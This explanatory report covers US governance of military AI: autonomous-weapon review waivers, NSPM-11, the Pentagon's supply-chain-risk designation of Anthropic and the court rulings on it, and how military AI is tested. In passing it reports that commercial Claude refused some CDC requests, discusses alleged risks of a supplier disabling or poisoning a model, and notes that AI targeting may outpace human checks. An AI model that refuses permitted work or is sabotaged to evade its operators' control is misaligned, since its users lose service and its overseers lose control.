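A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles an area, then dives on a target. Suppose the US Army has one whose operator picks each target from live video. It is semi-autonomous, so it has never needed senior review. Enemy jamming begins to cut the video link, and the army asks for a software update that would let the munition search a square five kilometres across for 20 minutes and attack any mobile rocket launcher it finds.

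After the update, the software selects the target, because "any mobile rocket launcher" is a class of targets, not a particular group. The airframe and warhead stay the same, but the directive expressly covers modifications that turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one. No exemption applies to a lethal munition used to attack, so the army needs both approvals.

On the normal route, the army sends its request to the policy under secretary's office before formal development. The three officials would need to be sure that the munition stays inside its square. If it loses track of its position, it must break off the attack, because jamming prevents contact with an operator. The officials would also want to know how it distinguishes a launcher from a lorry of similar shape, and what it does when a launcher stands beside a clinic. The army then builds the update and tests it against decoys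 and jamming. The second review follows, and if the officials refuse, the army may not field the munition. If they approve it and the army later retrains the software to target supply lorries instead, the army would probably have to start again with the first review because the target has changed.

Suppose a war begins after the army has tested the munition in open country but before it has tested it among civilian traffic. The Vice Chairman asks for a waiver, the Deputy Secretary grants it that afternoon, and the army ships the munition without the second approval.

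The waiver covers only the senior review and the approvals that go with it. The army must still test the munition realistically, certify that its operators have been trained and obtain a legal review. But unless the department's operational testing office oversees the programme, the directive no longer requires anyone outside the army to confirm that the testing was adequate. The army, which wants the munition, then decides for itself whether trials in open country are realistic enough for a square that contains a town.

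The Deputy Secretary could grant a narrower waiver that lasts 30 days and keeps the munition away from towns until the remaining tests are complete. This would meet most of the military need at much lower risk. The directive neither prevents nor requires such conditions.

### How often anyone has used the procedure

In 2019 a Defense Department spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both potentially lethal and autonomous enough to require the review, or the department had waived it for any that were. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* offered a third explanation, that the review was so demanding that no part of the department had tried to pass it.

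If no weapon qualified for review, the procedure was unused. If the department was issuing waivers, they had replaced the review. If developers were avoiding the review, it may have been working as a deterrent, or leading them to keep a nominal human selection step so that their weapons counted as semi-autonomous. The 2019 statement is consistent with all three explanations, because a weapon with a waiver has not, strictly, "been required" to undergo review.

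The statement is also seven years old, and the department has since said less. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Pressure to use the procedure was growing by then. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that Replicator, a programme to field drones in large numbers, might force the department to decide sooner which autonomous weapons it would allow. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. The public therefore does not know how many weapons have passed the review, failed it or skipped it.

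### The Barrier Removal Board

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treats internal approval largely as an obstacle. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) was addressed to senior leaders and combatant commanders. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, it created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. In remarks carried by Air University, Hegseth described a "barrier removal SWAT team", based in the research under secretary's office, that could also take problems to the Deputy Secretary. He listed test and evaluation among the barriers.

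This power has a much lower threshold than the waiver in Directive 3000.09. The directive requires an urgent military need, whereas the board can act whenever a rule slows things down, as nearly every safeguard does. The board meets every month, so an emergency measure has in effect become routine. It is also awkward to place the board with the research under secretary, who is responsible both for developing new technology and for approving autonomous weapons before development.

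It is unclear whether the board can waive the senior review. The review is a non-statutory requirement, so the reported wording covers it. That wording would also cover the testing and legal review that the directive's own waiver leaves in place. But the directive assigns the waiver to the Deputy Secretary, and lawyers usually read a specific rule as surviving a later general one. Congress might not be notified of a waiver from the board, because the duty to notify it applies to waivers under Directive 3000.09 and the department might argue that the board's waiver is not one of those.

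Hegseth's complaint about delay has some basis. Wood and Hamilton (2026) pointed out in *Winning by the Rules* that AI models in the field work better after retraining on recent battlefield data, but that testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. An army that fully retests every update may always be using outdated software. Wood and Hamilton still opposed simply cutting the rules, partly because many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly.

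One proposal is for the armed forces to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to advise on request, so that review happens during development. In the munition example, an adviser might have noticed a year earlier that nobody had planned a test among civilian traffic. Waivers would then seem necessary less often. The proposal would do little for weapons the army buys ready-made during a war, and it could not replace approvals, because companies could ignore the advisers.

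### NSPM-11 and the framework it rescinded

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered three documents within 90 days (by 3 September). Hegseth was to update Directive 3000.09. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, was to write the policy replacing the 2024 framework with OMB. The third document was a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". Officials must also review Directive 3000.09 every year. *Defining Autonomy* observed that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

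The memorandum gives little indication of what should happen to the senior review. In it, the White House called for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Hegseth could therefore cite the memorandum to justify either shortening the review or keeping it.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive so quickly. Gallego (2026) warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict or close American bases. He asked for answers by 26 June but had received none when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* later that month.

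NSPM-11 immediately rescinded the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), before the new governance policy was in place. The framework had prohibited nine kinds of AI use. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an immigration case. They could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimate.

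Officials could waive only the minimum practices for high-impact AI, such as the risk assessment and the realistic test, not these prohibitions. To grant a waiver, an agency's chief AI officer had to consult the privacy and civil liberties officers or other relevant officials, and then make a written determination. The grounds resembled those in M-25-21, but the officer could also waive a practice if following it would cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security". A waiver lasted at most a year, though the officer could renew it. The officer had to report the waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days.

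On paper, intelligence agencies and armed forces had a stricter waiver than civilian agencies have now, since M-25-21 sets no end date for waivers and allows 30 days to report them. The administration that issued the framework evidently thought a short deadline and an expiry date were compatible with secret work. The framework was in force for less than two years, too short a time to tell how well agencies followed it.

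The framework's rescission does not affect the loitering munition, because the framework left weapons to Directive 3000.09, but it probably does affect the target-recognition model. A model on an analyst's screen would probably have counted as high-impact if it was a principal basis for decisions about whom to attack, so someone would have had to test it or sign a waiver. Since June 2026, that duty has depended on whatever internal rules the department has kept, unless the replacement policy is in force.

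NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It requires compliance with civil liberties and privacy law, but contains no equivalent of the old rules on nuclear decisions and casualty estimates. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, dismissed the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That is a little harsh, since constitutional limits bind agencies whatever a memorandum contains, but compliance with a general duty to obey the law is much harder to check than compliance with a ban on a named use.

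By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no reissued directive was publicly known. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still relied on the 2023 text and described the senior review as part of current procedure. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, covered the department's plans for a new headquarters for drones and robots but did not mention a new version of the directive. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or signed an update that the department has not released. NSPM-11 does not require publication, but a separate law requires him to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

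It is harder to tell whether the other two documents are in force, because NSPM-11 does not require the governance policy to be published either and the annex is classified. For now, the 2023 directive is the best available guide to how the department approves autonomous weapons.

### What urgency cannot waive

| Rule | Where it comes from | Who could set it aside in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need |
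| Realistic testing and operator training | Directive 3000.09, outside the waiver | The Secretary, by amending the directive; possibly the Barrier Removal Board |
| Legal review of weapons | Directive 5000.01 and related policy | The Secretary, by amending the policy; possibly the Barrier Removal Board |
| Notice to Congress of a waiver | Statute | Congress only |
| Law of war | Treaties and custom | Nobody |

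The law of war has no emergency exception because its drafters wrote it for emergencies. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. Urgency can affect which precautions are feasible. If the army sends the munition into a town where the munition cannot tell a launcher from a bus, the attack is unlawful even if the Deputy Secretary has signed a waiver.

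Before the department acquires a weapon, its lawyers must review whether the armed forces could use it lawfully. The waiver in Directive 3000.09 does not remove this duty, but it does remove the requirement for three senior officials to verify that the lawyers have finished. Wood and Hamilton note that the United States has conducted these reviews since 1974 as a matter of policy. A later Secretary could therefore relax the directive that requires them. If a review were hurried or skipped, an unlawful weapon would still be unlawful, but the department might acquire it without knowing that.

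The United Kingdom has less freedom than the United States to waive legal review of new weapons, because it has ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the United States has not. Article 36 of that treaty obliges a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It has no exception for urgency, so British officials can do the review quickly but cannot lawfully skip it.

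The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compared the policies of Australia's allies on human control and found several wordings based on the same underlying law. The American directive requires appropriate human judgement, while Britain's Ministry of Defence has since 2022 opposed weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle. The British wording sounds stricter, but the loitering munition might satisfy it too, because involvement over a whole life cycle can include designing the weapon and choosing where to send it.

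American lawmakers have considered putting more of the directive into statute, where an official could not waive it alone. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would write into law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons, and would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The bill would also require "appropriate" human judgement in planning attacks, without defining the term. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June.

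### The chain of command as oversight

Officials who want faster approval often cite the chain of command. NSPM-11 attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", from voters through civilian leaders to the troops. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI.

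A commander can ban a munition from a town in minutes, which no court or auditor could do, and can discipline anyone who disobeys. The law of war makes commanders answerable for crimes they order and for some they fail to prevent. Soldiers also have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that might hit them. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new revision because he trusted the military to put reliability first. That incentive protects soldiers better than it protects foreign civilians, whom the army does not have to live with afterwards.

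The official also told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement over the use of force need not mean manual control of the weapon, and that American policy does not prohibit weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Once the loitering munition has its update, the last decision a human makes is to launch it.

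A person who approves every strike may still be checking very little. NOTUS reported that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, so each may have had far longer per attack, but no senior commander could have examined them all. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

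Early in the same campaign, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. The reports do not establish that AI caused the mistake, but they suggest that every level of a chain of command can approve a strike and still miss an error in the data, because each level relies on information from the one below. Commanders can also approve a target without knowing how often the model used to identify it is wrong, which only testing can measure.

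The chain of command therefore provides real oversight of how people behave, but much weaker oversight of whether a system works. It is weakest over the waiver, which the Vice Chairman requests and the Deputy Secretary grants. Both work under a Secretary who has told the department to treat testing delays as operational risks. If a captain believes the munition needs another month of trials and objects up the chain, the objection goes to the people who decided that the munition could not wait.

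## Emergency powers over AI companies and their systems

A supplier is outside the chain of command. It can refuse to sell an AI model, or sell it on condition that the buyer doesn't use it for certain work, and a waiver from the Deputy Secretary does not remove a condition in a contract. A government that wants to act quickly can then try to persuade the company, compel it or exclude it. In early 2026 the Defense Department negotiated with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, then threatened to compel it, and then excluded it. The formal designation came little more than a week after the threat.

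### Compelling a company to supply

The main American law for compelling companies is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Its definition of "national defense" includes homeland security, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster-relief law. Civilian disaster agencies and the military can therefore use the same powers, although separate rules govern how they test AI.

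The most common power is the priority order, which requires a company to perform a government contract before any other. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explained that agencies use it regularly, including for software, and that for AI it would give the government first access to the same product everyone else gets. On the night of the flood, the agency could in principle have a cloud company run its damage model before other customers' work. The agency would get its computing sooner, but the order would not improve how well the model had been tested.

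The president can also require a company to accept a contract it is able to fulfil, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he deems "necessary or appropriate". Governments rationed aluminium and copper this way in the 1950s and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but these broader powers are otherwise largely untested.

No court has settled whether the government's emergency powers reach an AI company's terms of use. If the army ordered Claude without the clause against autonomous weapons, the government would argue that it wanted the same model under different contract terms. The company would answer that its limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. A federal regulation helps the company somewhat. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for something it does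 not supply, or from a buyer unwilling to meet its regular terms of sale. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, still thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one magistrate judge refused to order it, though the FBI was relying on a vaguer law than the Defense Production Act. A company might also argue that its training choices are speech, which the government may not dictate. Retraining would be a poor emergency measure in any case, because someone would have to test the new model from the beginning or waive the tests.

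A company that disobeys an order risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court for help within days. But the government may never need to issue an order. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quoted, observed that the availability of a power can be enough to get a result through consultation. If a company gives way at that stage, a court has no order to review.

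The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) would narrow some of these powers. It would strike "or appropriate", so the president would have to deem an order necessary. The president could control the general civilian distribution of a material only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. That control could last a year, plus 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential.

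Only the change of wording would have helped Anthropic, since an order about one company's terms does not control general distribution. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from, which would make "necessary" hard to defend. The bill would also loosen the law by letting the president waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If "critical technologies" covers AI, the president might be able to waive the regulation that lets companies reject unusual orders.

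Five members from both parties sponsored H.R. 7688, which went to committee when it was introduced and will take effect only if Congress passes it. The bill would also renew the Act. As of February 2026, the latest extension ran only through September, so using these powers after that would require another renewal.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

An agency that no longer trusts a supplier can usually end the contract. A supply-chain-risk designation also keeps the supplier out of other companies' government work. Two laws allow such a designation, and the Defense Department used both against Anthropic.

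| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may act | Heads of the Defense Department and the military services' departments | Head of any executive agency |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | "Any person" may do such things, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Products covered | Technology for national security systems | Information technology more generally |
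| Warning to the company | Not required | Required, with 30 days to reply, unless the case is urgent |
| Where to challenge it | Federal trial court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |

Under both laws, an official must find in writing that the step is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The official must also notify committees of Congress. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Congress wrote section 3252 out of concern that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Lin presumed that Congress did not require advance warning to suppliers because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no right to it.

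Under section 4713, if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the head of the agency may exclude a supplier before notifying the company and Congress. The agency must complete the delayed steps as soon as practicable, consider the company's reply and change the decision if appropriate. Unlike the EU's rule on urgent face-matching, section 4713 sets no fixed deadline for the delayed steps, and the agency reviews its own decision.

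A supply chain risk designation under section 3252 would still allow a defence contractor to use Claude in its commercial business or in work for other agencies. The contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to help write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

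### From two use limits to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's usage policy for the Defense Department was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while those limits were in place, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

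That autumn the department asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written for. In January Hegseth ordered the department to include the clause in every contract for AI services.

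Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an undisputed account in the California court's order. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

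Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Defense Department for up to six months.

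Civilian agencies with no part in the dispute stopped using Claude within days, while the department that had declared it a danger to troops kept it for months. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

The formal designation came on 3 March and reached Anthropic the next day. It rested entirely on a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, assessed the risk posed by the company while also negotiating its contract. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

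### Whether the department used the urgent route

Court papers indicate that the government used the emergency route in section 4713, which allows it to act first and reconsider later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows a designation that took effect immediately on notice, followed in early June by a government decision on reconsideration. Anthropic challenged that decision too, and the court joined the two cases. An order of 8 April, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), refers to an urgent interest and to shortened statutory procedures.

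It is unclear whether the case was urgent. If the department feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, it had reason not to keep Claude for six months. The department could reply that it was fighting a war and that removing a working system overnight would also have endangered troops. That is a fair reason for a slow phase-out, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not have had 30 days to respond before the decision.

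Lin considered a similar question under section 3252 and found no urgency. She reasoned that the department decides when to install each new version of Claude, so worries about a future version did not justify acting before hearing from the company. Her reasoning did not bind the judges reviewing the section 4713 designation.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both California and Washington, because only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 law. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that a company has 60 days from notice to petition. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but chose the rarely used 2018 law.

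On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI during a war. The judges also cited Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and evidence that the company's refusal had been good for business. For months the section 3252 designation was blocked while the other remained in force, though both rested on the same determination.

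Lin gave final judgment on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include a company arguing openly over contract terms. The department had also broken its own procedure, because the record contained no discussion of a less intrusive measure and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence under secretary.

The government's factual case was also weak. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once the department installs a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users type. The department and its cloud providers test each version before use. Government lawyers then dropped the memorandum's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier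 than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it no longer trusted the company.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The department conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

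The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 requires no hostile motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, sets out the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority said that to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to grant it. The question was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority added that courts owe the department more deference when it assesses threats to national security, and found no breach of the Constitution.

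Katsas had suggested at the May hearing that the kill switch might not matter. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying the remaining concern was that "the model is unpredictable". That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every large AI model, including those of the companies that replaced Anthropic. The government's lawyer relied more on trust and on the prospect of "new red lines" in later negotiations.

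Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, manipulation would be a certainty, not just a risk, whenever a contractor was able and willing to enforce a limit the department found unreasonable. Her reading seems more natural because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering. The majority's best textual support is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where it had written "an adversary" in 2010.

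Because the two statutes are worded differently, both courts could be right about their own statutes. The wording doesn't resolve the conflict between their constitutional rulings, since Lin found retaliation and a denied hearing in the same events in which the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation.

Neither ruling is final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel had delayed the effect of its decision. The delay probably helps Anthropic little, because the court never suspended the designation itself. In California, the government appealed against the March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic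 blacklist* (2026) predicted an appeal against the August judgment too.

### What NSPM-11 requires in contracts

While the courts were still deciding the dispute, the White House wrote its position into procurement policy. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security AI, directs agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

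Anthropic's military models already met the technical half of this requirement, since the company had no access to them after delivery. It is less clear whether a contractual limit on use counts as a capability to "prevent use". A clause that lets a supplier end the contract after a breach might count, but one that only records a promise probably would not.

The rule against disabling systems is sensible, because a soldier should not lose a working system when a supplier changes its mind. But the rule also applies when the supplier finds a dangerous fault. If the maker of the target-recognition model learned that its latest version marked ambulances as hostile, it could warn the unit and offer a repair but could not switch the model off. The government would need someone on call with the authority to approve the repair at once, and NSPM-11 does not require that.

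Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontracts. The memorandum does not define what counts as a pattern or how often it must be repeated, and its policies range from rapid adoption of AI to a ban on ideological bias. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* noted that many observers saw the provision as a response to the Anthropic case.

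Under White House rules, an agency head may grant an exception to keep a disfavoured supplier that is necessary to national security, for instance for an operational need or for testing. The exception may last at most a year, whereas the civilian testing waiver has no end date. The agency head must personally report the exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

### A supplier's limits as a check

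Hegseth objected that the president and the public, "not unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces. He has a point about democratic authority, since Amodei answers to investors and a board. Another company may set different limits, or change them under new management, and the people whom the army targets or the government watches have no say in either case.

The objection is strongest in an emergency. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. By his account, an executive would be granting waivers during a battle, without the written criteria or the report that even M-25-21 requires. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If a company did offer such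 an arrangement, the department would be right to refuse it.

Civilian agencies can run into a supplier's limits on the use of its AI. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. During an outbreak, however, even a day's delay could matter. An agency that plans to rely on a commercial model in emergencies should find out beforehand which requests the model refuses.

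Suppliers also know things about their products that the army does not. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. A manufacturer's warning that its model is not reliable enough to choose targets is evidence about the product, like the load limit on a crane. If a government punishes companies for such warnings, it will receive fewer of them. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told the court that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

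The limit on surveillance is of a different kind. Claude may be capable of sorting through Americans' records, but legislators should decide whether the government does so. Rozenshtein argued that Congress should write the rules for military AI itself, and that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had done so. Until it does, a company that refuses is acting without a mandate from voters, but if no company refuses, the department alone decides what counts as lawful.

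The contract clause was a weak safeguard in any case. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so the clause did not provide external review, and the company had no technical means of enforcing its policy. Rival companies had reportedly accepted the department's terms already, so a refusal by one supplier mostly moves the work to another.

A refusal to sell also doesn't amount to control if the buyer can go elsewhere. It comes closer to control when the military depends on one product and needs months to replace it, as the six-month phase-out suggests it did here. NSPM-11's order to bring in advanced models from several suppliers is a better remedy for that dependence than ending contracts. With a tested alternative ready, the department could have let Anthropic go, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

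### Withdrawing a dangerous civilian system

Under the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's requirements, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system, and other member states and the European Commission may object.

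The company normally has at least ten working days to give its side before the authority acts. In urgent cases the authority may act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This closely resembles the emergency route in section 4713. The important difference is that a European regulator needs a finding about what the system does, whereas the D.C. Circuit allowed a designation that rested largely on the supplier's conduct in a negotiation.

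Until the EU AI Act's postponed high-risk requirements take effect, European regulators can enforce little beyond its outright prohibitions. The Act does not cover purely military systems. In the United States, M-25-21 requires civilian agencies to discontinue non-compliant AI systems, but each agency decides whether its own systems comply.

The AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. An American agency could also ask a provider to do these things, but without a formal request power backed by fines.

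An intelligence agency could informally ask an AI company to pause research that might expose weaknesses in encryption. The request might be wise, and the company would be free to refuse it. But the request would need no written finding, notice to Congress or end date, and if the company quietly agreed, a court would have no order to review.

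## How military AI is tested when the results are classified

The Defense Department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it, which weakened the government's claim in court that Anthropic might sabotage an update. But a test that would catch sabotage can still miss ordinary mistakes. People outside the government can seldom judge how good the tests are, because the department classifies many of the results and publishes little about the rest.

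Maven, which the department started in 2017, is a real counterpart to the combat unit's target-recognition model. It finds and labels objects in images and video so that analysts know where to look, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO audits federal agencies for Congress, and much of what the public knows about military testing comes from its reports.

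### From the company to the battlefield

A company that builds a target-recognition model first tests it on pictures kept out of the training data. If the pictures come from a classified sensor, only engineers with security clearances can see the results, and the company's best specialists may not be among them. Companies often publish scores for their general commercial models, but those scores come from tests on other pictures and other tasks.

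In developmental testing, the company and government testers look for design faults before production or deployment. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees this stage and sets its policy, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Government testers sometimes know little about the model they are testing. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force office complained to the auditors that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics. Testers can still count such a model's errors, but if they don't know which pictures the company trained it on, they can't be sure that their test pictures are new to it.

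Each service has its own organisation for operational testing, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Testers might try the model on decoys, farm lorries and half-hidden tanks seen through dust, and record what soldiers do with the boxes it draws around objects. The Army also runs simulated tests on digital copies of its vehicle ranges, so it can repeat a trial in different weather. This is a cheap way to run more trials, but it only covers conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

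A central office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, monitors the military services' testing. By law, it must approve the operational test plans of major weapon programmes. An analyst's software tool may not belong to any such programme, in which case the service that wants the tool may be the only body that reviews its test.

An official then decides whether to field the system. Some autonomous weapons need senior review at this point, unless the Deputy Secretary waives it. Someone in the army or a combatant command probably makes the decision for the target-recognition model. That person may learn of faults late. Staff at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers traditionally shared their findings only after signing the final report.

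Once an AI system is in use, the unit and the programme office should keep watching for errors. Errors are much harder to find in a war than in a flood. A rescue crew soon finds out whether a house was damaged, but perhaps no one will ever inspect a vehicle that the army has destroyed from the air.

| Stage | Who runs it | Who normally sees the results | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
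| Developer tests | The company | The company, and the government if the contract requires it | Scores for the commercial version, if the company publishes them |
| Developmental testing | The company and government testers | The programme office and the research under secretary's staff | Usually nothing |
| Operational testing | The service's test organisation | The service, and the central test office if it oversees the programme | Until 2026, a summary in the test office's annual report for some programmes |
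| Fielding decision | An official in the service or command, or senior reviewers | Those officials and their advisers | Sometimes that the system is in use, rarely the evidence |
| Monitoring | The unit and the programme office | The chain of command | Usually nothing, unless a serious accident leads to an inquiry |

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers show the model 300 vehicles and it labels every one correctly. Let p be the chance that it fails on any one vehicle. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

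(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

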